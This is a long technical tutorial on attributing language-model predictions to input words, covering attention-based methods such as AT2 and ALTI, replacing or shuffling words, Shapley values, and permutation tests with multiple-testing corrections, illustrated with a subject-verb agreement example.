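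The AT2 paper tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions and summarised articles, and on a small DeepSeek reasoning model, where the sources included the model's own earlier reasoning. It measured how much the response's log-probability fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random sources. AT2 consistently did better on both measures than simply averaging attention weights or using a gradient method. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each example, which needs at least 32 extra runs of the language model per example.

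Plain averaging worked acceptably for some models but very poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. In one case, the model had generated the claim that a football player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. The average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted the parts of the article about his field goals. The attention weights contained the relevant information, but only in some heads, and averaging across heads obscured it.

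AT2 is also fast. On Llama 3.1 8B, computing the scores took less than half as long as one forward pass and about an eighth as long as one backward pass. These times include recomputing the attention weights it needs, a step that lets AT2 work even with fast attention code. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions did almost as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

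AT2's coefficients are learned by removing parts of the context, and its tests use the same kind of removal, so a strong result is not independent evidence that attention explains a model. Any flaw in that procedure, such as the model responding to unnaturally incomplete texts, also affects AT2. AT2 is also trained to explain the probability of a whole response. To explain why a model prefers "are" to "is", an analyst would have to retrain it on the log-odds of the two words, preferably with many different sentences that involve subject-verb agreement.

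### Choosing a method

All of these methods require a model whose internal states or attention weights the analyst can read. They compare as follows:

| Method | Computation for one prediction | Specific to a chosen word? |
|---|---|---|
| Value-vector lengths, contribution weights | one forward run | no |
| GlobEnc, ALTI | one forward run, all positions | no |
| ALTI-Logit | one forward run, all positions | yes |
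| Gradient-weighted attention | one forward run, one backward pass | yes |
| Relevance propagation | one forward run, one backward pass with special rules | yes |
| Value Zeroing | up to one extra pass per token | no |
| AT2 | less than one forward run, after about 64,000 for training | only if trained for it |

For a question like why a model predicts "are" rather than "is", the options are the methods with a "yes" in the last column. ALTI-Logit has the best results on this kind of sentence, but those results come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters. Gradient-weighted attention is easier to set up for a larger model, and agreement between it and ALTI-Logit would be more convincing than either alone. If the software supports relevance propagation, CP-LRP is the version with better evidence for approximating leave-one-out.

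Value-vector lengths can help an analyst who already has an attention map see how much of it comes from attention sinks. Contribution weights do this better with little more effort, so there is seldom a reason to use lengths alone. Neither should be used to explain why the model chose a particular word.

AT2 is worth using to explain many predictions from the same model. Its total compute, including training, is lower than that of a method that runs the model 32 extra times per prediction once there are more than about 2,000 predictions to explain.

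For a short text such as "The keys to the cabinet probably", removing each word in turn takes only six extra runs, so a corrected map saves no computation. It can still show which layers and heads carry the information. In a 10,000-token document, a map can narrow the search to a few dozen candidates, whose effects the analyst can then measure directly.

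## Measuring a word's effect by replacing or permuting it

The direct way to measure a word's effect is to change the word, run the model again and compare the two predictions. But the result depends on the replacement. A poor choice can make an unimportant word seem to have a large effect, or hide the effect of an important one.

Researchers use "permutation" for four procedures that are easy to confuse:

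- swapping a word for words from the same slot in other examples
- shuffling the order of the words in a text
- shuffling the attention weights inside a head
- randomly relabelling results or flipping their signs, to test whether an effect could be chance

Only word swaps and order shuffles change the text that the model reads. Permutation importance is the average effect of the word swaps.

### Permutation importance for one slot

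Suppose an analyst wants to know how much a model relies on the subject noun when it chooses between "are" and "is". The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect sentences with the same slots, such as "The keys to the cabinet probably" and "The label on the bottles probably".
2. For each sentence, compute the log-odds of the correct verb form over the wrong one.
3. Replace the subject noun with the subject noun of another sentence, leaving the rest unchanged.
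4. Recompute the log-odds, still counting the original verb form as correct.
5. Repeat with other substitutes, and average the falls over all substitutes and sentences.

With N sentences and K substitutes for each, this gives

importance = (1/NK) Σₙ Σₖ [s(sentence n) − s(sentence n with substitute k)]

where s is the log-odds of the correct form. If the analyst used the log-odds of "are" over "is" for every sentence instead, opposite changes would cancel out. Suppose that exchanging the two subjects lowers these log-odds from 1.10 to −1.30 in the first sentence and raises them from −1.00 to 1.40 in the second. The changes average zero, although the noun reversed the preferred verb both times. The log-odds of the correct form fall by 2.40 in both sentences. Substitutes should also have as many tokens as the original word, because otherwise the swap shifts the positions of all later words.

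*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the permutation method for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. For each tree, Breiman shuffled one variable's values among the examples that the tree had not seen in training and recorded how much the error rate rose. In one dataset, the forest predicted the party of each of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on one of the issues tripled the error rate.

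According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler stopped using the error rate in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended using the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. Log-odds have a similar advantage because they can change even when the preferred verb stays the same.

### Swaps that produce impossible sentences

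Exchanging subjects between the two example sentences also produces "The label to the cabinet probably". The preposition depends on the noun, so swapping subjects freely creates combinations that rarely occur in real text. The model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it handles normal sentences.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe the same problem with tables of data. If a table records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the model has to make predictions for cases it has never seen. They ran a simulation with ten variables whose true importance they knew. When two variables had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and small neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same true importance. Linear models ranked them correctly, so the error came from how the flexible models behaved where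 they had no data.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, point out that common ways of estimating Shapley values have this flaw too, because they also combine feature values that never occur together. They propose restricting the swaps so that the new examples resemble real ones. For the noun slot, an analyst could swap subjects only between sentences with the same preposition, which would allow "The door to the cabinet" but not "The label to the cabinet".

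However, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) shows that restricting the swaps can substantially underestimate the importance of a variable that is strongly correlated with others. If the rest of the example almost determines the variable's value, every permitted substitute is close to the original, so the prediction barely changes. The result then measures only what the variable adds to the others, and the model may rely on the variable much more than that.

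### Deletion, masking, fillers and substitutes

To explain a single sentence, an analyst may have no other examples to take words from. There are several alternatives, and each one answers a slightly different question:

| Change | Example | Question | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | The to the cabinet probably | What does the model predict from the other words alone? | Broken grammar and shifted positions |
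| Block attention to it | The (keys) to the cabinet probably | What does it predict if no position can read this word? | A gap unlike anything in training |
| Insert a mask or filler | The _ to the cabinet probably | What does it predict if it knows that something stood here? | The filler has effects of its own |
| Use a language model's substitutes | The door to the cabinet probably | What does this word add to what the context suggests? | Substitutes may repeat the same information |

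Deletion works well for optional words such as "probably", whose removal leaves the sentence grammatical. Deleting "keys" leaves the sentence without a subject, so the prediction may change because the sentence is now ungrammatical, even if the model made little use of "keys".

*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical classifier of film reviews that labels every ungrammatical sentence negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive, but deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and the label negative. Almost every word in a positive review therefore appears important, and almost every word in a negative review appears irrelevant, whatever the words mean.

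Blocking attention to a token, unlike deleting it, leaves the other tokens' positions unchanged. Lan and colleagues tested their attention maps this way, changing the attention mask so that no position could attend to the chosen token. As with deletion, the remaining tokens then receive the blocked token's share of attention. If that token is an attention sink, this redistribution may change the prediction more than the loss of the word does.

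Masking suits models like BERT, which were trained on text containing mask tokens, but most left-to-right models had no such tokens in their training. Even for masked-word models, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) warns that masking is likely to produce inputs unlike the training data, and proposes building models that support masking. Replacing the word's vector with zeros or an average vector doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) notes that such vectors can themselves introduce artificial information.

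A neutral filler word is also hard to find. "Thing" is vague, but it is singular, so replacing "keys" with "thing" would change the grammatical number that determines the verb form. "Sheep" has the same form in the singular and the plural, but it introduces an animal into a sentence about a cabinet.

Replacing context words can harm a model's predictions more than deleting them. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested an LSTM on words that had already occurred within the previous 50 tokens. Deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity for these words by almost 9%, while replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%, probably because the replacements misled the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing scores only when they come from the same kind of change.

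Harbecke and Alt's own method asks a language model for substitutes that fit the context, and weights each one by its probability:

effect of word = f(original) − Σ p(substitute | context) × f(text with substitute)

Here f is the probability of the class or word being explained. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only this method gave "forced" a high score. BERT's substitutes for it included "warm" and "beautiful", which made the review positive, and "cold" and "old", which left it negative.

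Across three classification tasks, the choice of method changed the scores considerably. These are the average correlations with the scores from language-model substitutes:

| Task | Deletion | "Unknown" token |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Is the review positive or negative? | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The correlations are lowest for grammaticality, probably because deleting a word often changes whether a sentence is grammatical. The correlations show that the methods disagree, but not which of them is right.

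Substitutes from a language model give predictable words low scores, even if the model being explained relies on them heavily. The sum in the formula includes the original word, which contributes no change. If the context gives that word a probability of 0.8, the score can be at most 0.2 times the average change from the other candidates. The problem gets worse if the proposing model's input includes the verb. For "The ___ to the cabinet probably are", it will suggest mostly plural nouns, and the measured effect of the noun's number nearly disappears. The analyst should therefore give it only the words before the verb.

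*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) adds that a language model may produce text that is grammatical but makes no sense for the task, and that errors are likely to accumulate when it replaces several words at once.

### The substitutes define the question

Even with perfectly natural sentences, the effect of "keys" depends on which nouns replace it. Suppose that the original log-odds of "are" over "is" are 1.10, as before, and that six substitutes give these invented results:

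| Plural substitute | Log-odds | Singular substitute | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| doors | 1.00 | key | −1.39 |
| locks | 1.20 | door | −1.30 |
| guides | 0.95 | lock | −1.45 |
| average fall | 0.05 | average fall | 2.48 |

Replacing "keys" with other plural nouns tests whether the specific word matters, and it hardly does. Replacing it with singular nouns also changes the grammatical number, and the preferred verb changes with it. The average fall would be about 1.27 if the pool had equal numbers of singular and plural nouns, and 0.54 if one noun in five were singular. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't interpret "the importance of keys is 0.54" without knowing the mix of nouns in the pool.

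An analyst should therefore choose the pool of substitute words to match the question and report it with the result. To isolate the effect of number, the best single substitute is "key", because it changes almost nothing except number. The plural pool is a useful control because it shows how much the log-odds vary when number stays the same.

Replacing "cabinet" with "drawer" likewise tests whether the particular noun matters, while replacing it with "cabinets" tests whether its singular form makes the model favour "is". If the log-odds rise after the second change, the singular noun was making the correct verb less likely.

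An average can also hide large effects in opposite directions. If one plural substitute raises the log-odds by 1 and another lowers them by 1, the average is zero even though the choice of noun matters. It helps to report the spread of the individual changes, or at least the smallest and largest, alongside the average.

### Redundant words

Changing one word at a time can miss the effect of words that carry the same information. Suppose a text contains two cues to the next word, and the model gives that word a probability of 0.9 if at least one cue is present and 0.2 if neither is. Removing either cue alone has no effect, so leave-one-out would score both as irrelevant, even though removing both lowers the probability by 0.7.

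Shapley values handle this case by averaging each cue's effect over the orders in which the cues could be added to the text. The first cue added raises the probability by 0.7, and the second has no further effect. Each cue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a value of 0.35.

But Shapley values can't distinguish redundant cues from cues that work only together:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
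|---|---|---|
| Probability with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability with one | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Probability with both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect of removing one | 0 | 0.7 |
| Effect of removing both | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.35 | 0.35 |

For a pair of words, the individual and joint effects are more informative than Shapley values, and computing them takes only four runs of the model. With more words, the number of combinations grows quickly, and Shapley values become a useful summary. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses them to estimate how adjectives in a prompt affect a model's accuracy.

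Redundancy is easy to find in ordinary text. In "These keys to the cabinet probably", both "These" and "keys" mark the subject as plural. Changing only "keys" to "key" produces the ungrammatical "These key", and the model may still get the plural from "These". Changing both words to "This key" keeps the text natural and measures their joint effect.

A much larger example comes from Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They gave models the reasoning that the same models had written earlier for difficult mathematics problems, after removing or masking parts of the input, and made them answer immediately. For GPT-OSS-120B, the share of correct answers was:

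| Change | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 91.3% |
| Remove the question | 89.3% |
| Mask the letters, leaving numbers and symbols | 96.0% |
| Mask the answer wherever it occurs in the reasoning | 73.3% |
| All three | 18.8% |

The losses from making the three changes separately add up to 15.3 percentage points, but making all three at once causes a loss of 72.5 points. The question seems almost useless as long as the model can find the answer elsewhere. Someone who tested only one part at a time would greatly underestimate how much the model could use it.

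*Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (Cífka and Liutkus, 2022) describes a related method that starts with only the last word of the context and adds earlier words one at a time. Each word's score is how much closer it brings the prediction to the one made with the longest context. The method uses only one of the orders that the Shapley value averages over, so the later of the two redundant cues would get all the credit and the earlier one none. A low score for an early word therefore means that it adds little to the words after it, and the model might still rely on it if those words were different.

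### Shuffling the order of words

Replacing words tests which ones affect the prediction, and permuting them tests the effect of their order. "The keys to the cabinet probably" and "The cabinet to the keys probably" contain the same words, but the first needs "are" and the second "is". A model that only counted singular and plural nouns would give both the same log-odds of "are" versus "is", so any difference must come from word order.

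Most shuffling studies look at whole passages. Khandelwal et al. (2018) found that an LSTM used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words within a 20-token window mattered mainly when the window was right before the predicted word. Shuffling all the words more than 50 tokens away did not make the model's predictions worse, but replacing those words with unrelated text did. The model therefore still used the distant words, but apparently only as a rough indication of the topic.

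O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, raised an important objection to this kind of test. A model trained on normal text may do badly on shuffled text because the input is strange, even if the shuffling removed nothing that it could use. They therefore trained new models, with the design of GPT-2, on text whose more distant part was already shuffled or thinned out. They then computed

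information lost = (loss with changed context − loss with full context) / (loss without the distant context − loss with full context)

The result is 0 if the change removes nothing useful and 1 if the changed words are no better than none. The changed part was 512 tokens long, and the models predicted words up to 512 tokens after it:

| Change to the distant context | Lost, next 256 tokens | Lost, following 256 tokens |
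|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle within groups of three words | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

These percentages are shares of a small benefit, since extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%. Even losing 84% of that benefit has little effect on the average prediction. Among the nearer words, deleting everything except the nouns removed just 20% of the useful information. The damage was much greater when a model trained on normal text received contexts with such deletions, which confirms that unnatural input can exaggerate the effect of a change.

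Retraining solves this problem, but it measures what a model could learn to extract from the altered text. An analyst usually wants to know what an existing model did with a particular text, and replacing words with natural substitutes is better for that than retraining.

*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) finds that larger models do benefit from the order of distant text. Barenholtz gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,024 tokens of context, either intact or shuffled, from ten collections of text and speech. Intact order still helped at distances near 1,000 tokens. The benefit per token was roughly inversely proportional to distance, so tokens 100 to 1,000 places back contributed about as much in total as those 10 to 100 places back.

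This doesn't entirely overturn the older result, because the main test shuffled the whole context, including the words closest to the prediction. When Barenholtz kept the nearer words intact and shuffled only a distant stretch, the effect of order declined faster. The order of whole sentences had almost no effect beyond about 100 tokens. He also removed one sentence at a time and found that 55–60% of sentences more than 500 tokens away improved the prediction, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance if the sentences had no real effect.

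How much order matters also depends on the task. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of a sentence in six yes-or-no classification tasks. In five of them, BERT-like models kept 75–90% of their correct answers (guessing would give 50%). In the sixth, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, they kept only about 51%. Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast in newer models. Shuffling every word of the reasoning hardly changed two of three models' accuracy on mathematics problems, but reduced the third's from 91% to 62%. On programming problems, the same change reduced one model's accuracy from 56% to below 1%. The mathematical reasoning often states the final answer, which a model can still find after shuffling, but a shuffled program no longer works.

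Predicting subject-verb agreement is more like judging grammaticality than classifying sentiment, so evidence that models tolerate shuffled text doesn't show that they would tolerate it in examples such as "The keys to the cabinet". Shuffling also gives one result for a whole passage, not a score for each word.

### Masking words in a system prompt

In *Word Importance Explains How Prompts Affect Language Model Outputs*, Hackmann, Mahmoudian and colleagues (2024) changed individual words in system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before a user's message. Their method was inspired by permutation importance, but they replaced each word with an underscore instead of with words from other prompts. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama2-13B, which are now old, but the method works with any model that returns text, including closed ones.

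For each masked word, they generated three answers and measured a property of the text, such as its length, how easy it was to read or how close it was to a given topic. The score was the average absolute difference from the answers to the original prompt:

importance of word k = average of |f(original answer) − f(answer with word k masked)|

To test the scores, they added instructions such as "Give a detailed answer" to the prompts. Instructions with a large effect on the answers tended to contain at least one high-scoring word, and this correlation was positive for every combination of model, dataset, instruction and measure. This is fairly weak support for the scores, because it doesn't show that the highest-scoring word caused the effect.

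The largest single-word score was usually greater than the effect of the whole instruction. The instruction "Respond in the form of a long story" was an exception, as it often affected the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers more than any single word did. Hackmann and colleagues suggest that "long" and "story" both had an effect but that the model needed the full phrase, and they recommend masking several words together.

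The absolute value in the formula also keeps random differences between answers from cancelling out. The models chose their words partly at random, so even two answers to the same prompt would differ. If answer length followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 40 words, a word with no effect would still score about 45. Taking the highest score among several words makes this worse. It would be better to average over several answers to each version of the prompt before comparing the versions, and to run a control with nothing masked to measure the score that chance alone produces. Where a model provides token probabilities, using them directly avoids this noise.

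### The cost of replacement

The number of runs grows with every part of the design. For 200 sentences of 12 words each, with 20 substitutes per word, an analyst needs

200 × 12 × 20 = 48,000 forward passes

plus 200 for the original sentences. Each pass gives the probabilities of both "are" and "is", so comparing the verbs costs nothing extra. A left-to-right model can also reuse its results for the words before the replaced one, which nearly halves the computation if the replacements are spread evenly over the sentence. Testing only the subject noun takes 4,000 passes instead of 48,000.

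Exact Shapley values would take 4,096 runs for a 12-word sentence and more than 800,000 for the whole set, even with a single filler. Averaging over 50 random orders per sentence would reduce the total for the set to about 110,000.

In long documents, changing groups of words first takes less computation. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests rankings of input tokens by changing the tokens in at most 20 groups, so each test takes no more than 21 passes. Hackmann and colleagues suggest starting with whole sections of a prompt and moving on to paragraphs, sentences and words only where a section matters. Two redundant sections can each appear unimportant, so an analyst should remove some of the low-scoring sections together before ruling them out.

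## Testing whether an effect could be chance

Replacing a plural subject with a singular noun might lower the log-odds of the correct verb form in most sentences and raise them in a few. If the analyst reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling text, the same input always gives the same result, so the effect in any one sentence isn't random. The choice of sentences does introduce chance, because another set might show a smaller average fall or none. A permutation test checks whether the average fall is larger than chance would readily explain.

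### How a permutation test works

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that the analyst hopes to rule out. Here it could be that the replacement is as likely to raise the log-odds by a given amount as to lower them by that amount. If so, the effects the analyst found would have been just as likely with any of their signs flipped. Other null hypotheses allow other rearrangements of the data, such as exchanging the labels of two groups. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, call the choice of rearrangement perhaps the most important aspect of the test.

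The analyst then chooses a statistic, such as the mean effect, and computes it for the actual results and for B random rearrangements:

p = (1 + number of rearrangements at least as extreme) / (1 + B)

A small p means that few rearrangements match the actual result. Many researchers call a result significant if p is at most 0.05. When the null hypothesis is true, p is this low at most 5% of the time. But p is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

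The added 1s count the actual result as one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that without them, a test with 20 rearrangements and a threshold of 0.05 has a false-positive rate of 9.5% instead of 5%. The p-value can also be exactly zero, which is a serious problem when there are many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 rearrangements each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero by chance, and no stricter threshold will remove them.

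### Flipping the signs of sentence effects

Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.9, 0.4, 1.2, −0.1, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 in eight sentences. The falls sum to 4.7, with a mean of 0.5875. Each effect can keep its sign or change it, so there are 2⁸ = 256 sign patterns, few enough to compute them all.

If every effect were positive, the sum would be 4.9. Only that pattern and the actual one have a sum of at least 4.7, and reversing all their signs gives −4.9 and −4.7. So 4 of the 256 patterns are at least as extreme as the actual result, and the two-sided p is 4/256 = 0.016. We don't need to add 1 because the full list already includes the actual result. In code, the comparison needs a small tolerance because rounding errors can make the program miss patterns that tie with the actual result.

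The sign-flip test goes back to Ronald Fisher, who applied it in 1935 to Charles Darwin's measurements of 15 pairs of maize plants. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that 15 pairs give 32,768 sign patterns, and Fisher had no computer. With more than about 20 sentences, analysts normally draw sign patterns at random and use the formula with the added 1s.

Very small samples can't produce a small p. The observed pattern and its mirror image always count toward p, so the two-sided p is at least 2/2ⁿ for n sentences. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives this minimum as 2/256, or about 0.008, for eight units. With five sentences the minimum is 0.0625, so even five large effects in the same direction would not be significant at 0.05.

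The test assumes that effects are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, which is a stronger condition than an average of zero. Suppose a replacement lowers the log-odds by 0.1 in nine sentences out of ten and raises them by 0.9 in the tenth. The average effect is zero, but a random set of eight sentences has a 43% chance of including only sentences where the log-odds fall, and the test then gives a p of 0.008. An analyst who took that result as evidence of an average fall would be wrong far more than 5% of the time.

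The problem fades in large samples. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that the error rate approaches the intended level even for very skewed data. With eight sentences, it is better to use a design in which the symmetry follows from the null hypothesis. For example, the analyst can replace "keys" once with "door" and once with "doors", and take the difference between the two falls. If the noun's number didn't matter, either replacement would be equally likely to produce the larger fall, and swapping them would only flip the sign of the difference. Taking the difference also cancels any fall caused merely by replacing the word.

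### Ranking a word against its substitutes

Sign flips are useless for a single sentence, which has only one effect. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, instead compare the original word with K substitutes that fit the context:

p = (1 + number of substitutes that score at least as high as the original) / (1 + K)

In the running example, the score would be the log-odds of "are" over "is". The null hypothesis is that the original word's score is no higher than expected from a random substitute. Burns and colleagues chose this null hypothesis because changing any input to a neural network changes its output at least slightly, so a null hypothesis of no effect would always be false.

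This test can be misleading for "The keys to the cabinet probably". Suppose that 45 of 99 substitutes for "keys" are plural nouns that favour "are" at least as much as "keys" does, and the other 54 are singular nouns that favour "is". Then p = (1 + 45)/(1 + 99) = 0.46, which is far from significant, even though whether the noun in that slot is singular or plural determines the prediction. This happens because "keys" is a typical plural noun, and the test only detects words that are unusual compared with their substitutes.

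An effect can also have a low p-value but be too small to matter. If "keys" gives log-odds of 1.10 and all 99 substitutes give 1.09, p is 0.01 even though the choice of word makes almost no difference. Because p depends only on how the scores rank, the analyst should also report the range of scores among the substitutes.

To test whether number matters in this sentence, the analyst can label each substitute as singular or plural and compare the mean log-odds of the two groups. Shuffling the labels shows how large a difference would arise if they were irrelevant. Here every plural scores higher than every singular noun, so random shuffles will almost certainly never match the actual difference. If none of 9,999 shuffles matches it, p is 1/10,000. This result applies only to this sentence and these nouns.

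### Shuffling labels between outputs and word classes

Label shuffling also works for models that return only sampled text. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a test that draws k answers to the original prompt and k to a changed one, measures how much the two groups differ, then shuffles the answers between the groups. Because sampling is random, the test can be applied to a single prompt.

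A permutation test needs more than the three answers per masked word that Hackmann and colleagues generated. With three answers to each version of the prompt, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Each split has a mirror image with an equally large difference, so a two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.1. Five answers to each version allow 252 splits and a p-value as low as 2/252, or about 0.008.

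Rahimi and colleagues tested whether a word's position matters differently for content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for function words, such as determiners and prepositions. For each layer of four models, they computed what share of a class's importance came from the first two and the last two of ten positions. They then shuffled the class labels among the words of eight texts 1,000 times, keeping each class the same size, and recomputed the difference between the classes after each shuffle.

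A difference counted as significant only if it passed a correction for the number of layers and had the same direction in all four models. In most layers, the last positions held a larger share of the importance for function words than for content words. The first positions held a larger share for content words. Both differences shrank towards zero in the final layer.

The four models agree, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke in one of them. However, shuffling the labels word by word treats each occurrence of "the" as separate evidence. A few very common words could produce much of the difference, which would then be weak evidence about function words in general. A stricter test would give all occurrences of the same word the same label in each shuffle.

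### Tests on attention weights

Researchers have also applied permutation tests to attention weights. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) study steering, which means changing a model's internal states to alter its answers. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, they put a prefix such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" before a question to find the layers in which a chosen later token attends strongly to the prefix.

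For each head, they added up the chosen token's attention weights on the prefix. They then shuffled the weights among positions 500 times and recomputed the sum each time, counting the head as significant if p was at most 0.01. They did not shuffle the weight on the first token, which is often an attention sink, or the chosen token's weight on itself. Otherwise, whether a sink weight of 0.8 landed inside the prefix could largely determine each shuffled sum. In a replication, the actual sum should also exclude the first token, or the sink alone could make the head significant.

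The p-value is the plain count divided by 500, without adding 1 to both numbers, so it can be zero. At this threshold, omitting the 1s raises the false-positive rate only from 1% to about 1.2%.

A significant result shows that the head puts more attention on the prefix than a random arrangement of the same weights would. It doesn't show that the prefix influenced the answer, because the test doesn't involve changing the input, measuring the output, or using the value vectors.

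Shuffling also assumes that all eligible positions would receive similar attention if the prefix were irrelevant. The prefix comes near the start of the prompt, so a head that generally attends more to early positions could pass the test with any prefix. An unrelated prefix of the same length would be a useful control.

Davarmanesh and colleagues have separate evidence that the layers they identified are useful. In an experiment with 25 concepts, they changed the model's states and observed its answers, which the permutation test doesn't do. Steering the layers with the largest number of significant results worked much better than steering those with the fewest.

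For a single word, this kind of test amounts to ranking attention weights. For attention from "probably", only four tokens would be eligible ("keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet"), so even the one with the highest weight would have a p-value of about 0.25. A p-value of 0.01 would require at least 100 eligible tokens.

### Testing many words at once

An analyst who tests 40 words at a threshold of 0.05 will get two false positives on average if none of the words has an effect. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

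The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/40 = 0.00125. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the tests depend on one another. With B permutations, the smallest possible p is 1/(1 + B), so the analyst needs at least 799 permutations for any word to pass. A two-sided sign-flip test also needs at least 11 sentences, because the smallest possible p with ten is about 0.002.

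*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability (2025)* shows why correcting for multiple tests matters. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with random weights, where several internal measurements correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive. A correction removes false findings of this kind, but not effects that are larger than chance and no larger than those in an untrained network, so the same analysis is also worth running on a copy of the model with random weights.

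When there are hundreds of tests, the Bonferroni correction can miss many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m for m tests, the next with twice that, and so on. The largest p-value at or below its threshold and all smaller ones count as significant. Rahimi and colleagues used this procedure across layers.

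Burns and colleagues also developed a faster test that needs only one substitute per word. If a word is no different from its substitute, it is as likely to score higher as lower. The number of words that score much lower than their substitutes can therefore be used to estimate how many score much higher by chance. For example, if 200 words score at least 0.5 higher than their substitutes and 19 score at least 0.5 lower, the estimated share of false positives among the 200 is (1 + 19)/200 = 10%.

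A variant of the test detects effects in both directions. Applied to 95,518 words from 1,000 film reviews in a BERT model, it marked about 4% (roughly 3,800) as significant, including "terrible" and "disappointed". With false positives limited to 15% of the significant words, some 570 of these could be false. The limit is guaranteed only if the tests are independent, and tests on words in the same review are not. In simulations the share of false positives nearly always stayed within the limit, but in one case with correlated inputs the test found at most 2.5% of the inputs that mattered.

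Permutation tests can also account for the dependence directly. For each sign pattern, the analyst flips or keeps the signs of all 40 word effects from a sentence together, then records the largest absolute standardised mean. A word is significant if its own absolute standardised mean exceeds 95% of these maxima. Hemerik notes that such methods can be much more powerful than standard corrections because they adapt to how the tests are related.

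No correction helps if the analyst picks the word with the largest effect and reports only its test. The measured effect is also likely to be too large, since luck probably helped the word come first. Measuring the effect again on new sentences avoids both problems.

### Effects from the same sentence

Suppose an analyst tries 20 substitutes in each of eight sentences and treats the 160 effects as independent. If the substitutes in a sentence all have nearly the same effect, the extra ones add almost no information. Copying each of the eight effects in the worked example 20 times would reduce p from 0.016 to less than 10⁻²⁰ without adding any evidence.

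The simplest solution is to average the effects within each sentence and flip the signs of the averages. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly flips the sign of one difference per cluster of related measurements. Flipping the signs of all the effects in a sentence together, which *Multi-level block permutation* calls whole-block exchangeability, has the same purpose.

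Comparing words in the same sentence requires a different procedure. To test whether nouns have larger effects than prepositions, the analyst can shuffle the labels "noun" and "preposition" only within each sentence. Differences between sentences then can't produce a false result, because every shuffle leaves them unchanged.

The right unit for the test may be larger than a sentence. Sentences from the same template or document are likely to have similar effects, so they should count as one unit. If two sentences swap subjects, both effects depend on the same two nouns, so the pair should also count as one unit.

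### Significant effects that hardly matter

With enough data, even a tiny effect becomes significant. Suppose the average fall in log-odds is 0.01, which changes the odds by about 1%, and the standard deviation between sentences is 0.5:

| Sentences | Approximate p |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 |
| 40,000 | 0.00006 |

The effect is the same in every row. *Lost in Translation?* (2026), a study of medieval Occitan, reports an average change in confidence of 0.0003 that was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

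An analyst should therefore report the size of the effect with a confidence interval. To get one from the sign-flip test, the analyst subtracts each candidate value from every effect, repeats the test, and keeps the value if the test doesn't reject it at 0.05. For the eight sentences above, this gives an interval from 0.23 to 0.93 around the mean of 0.59. The replacement therefore divides the odds of the correct verb by about 1.8 on average, but the true factor could plausibly be from 1.3 to 2.5.

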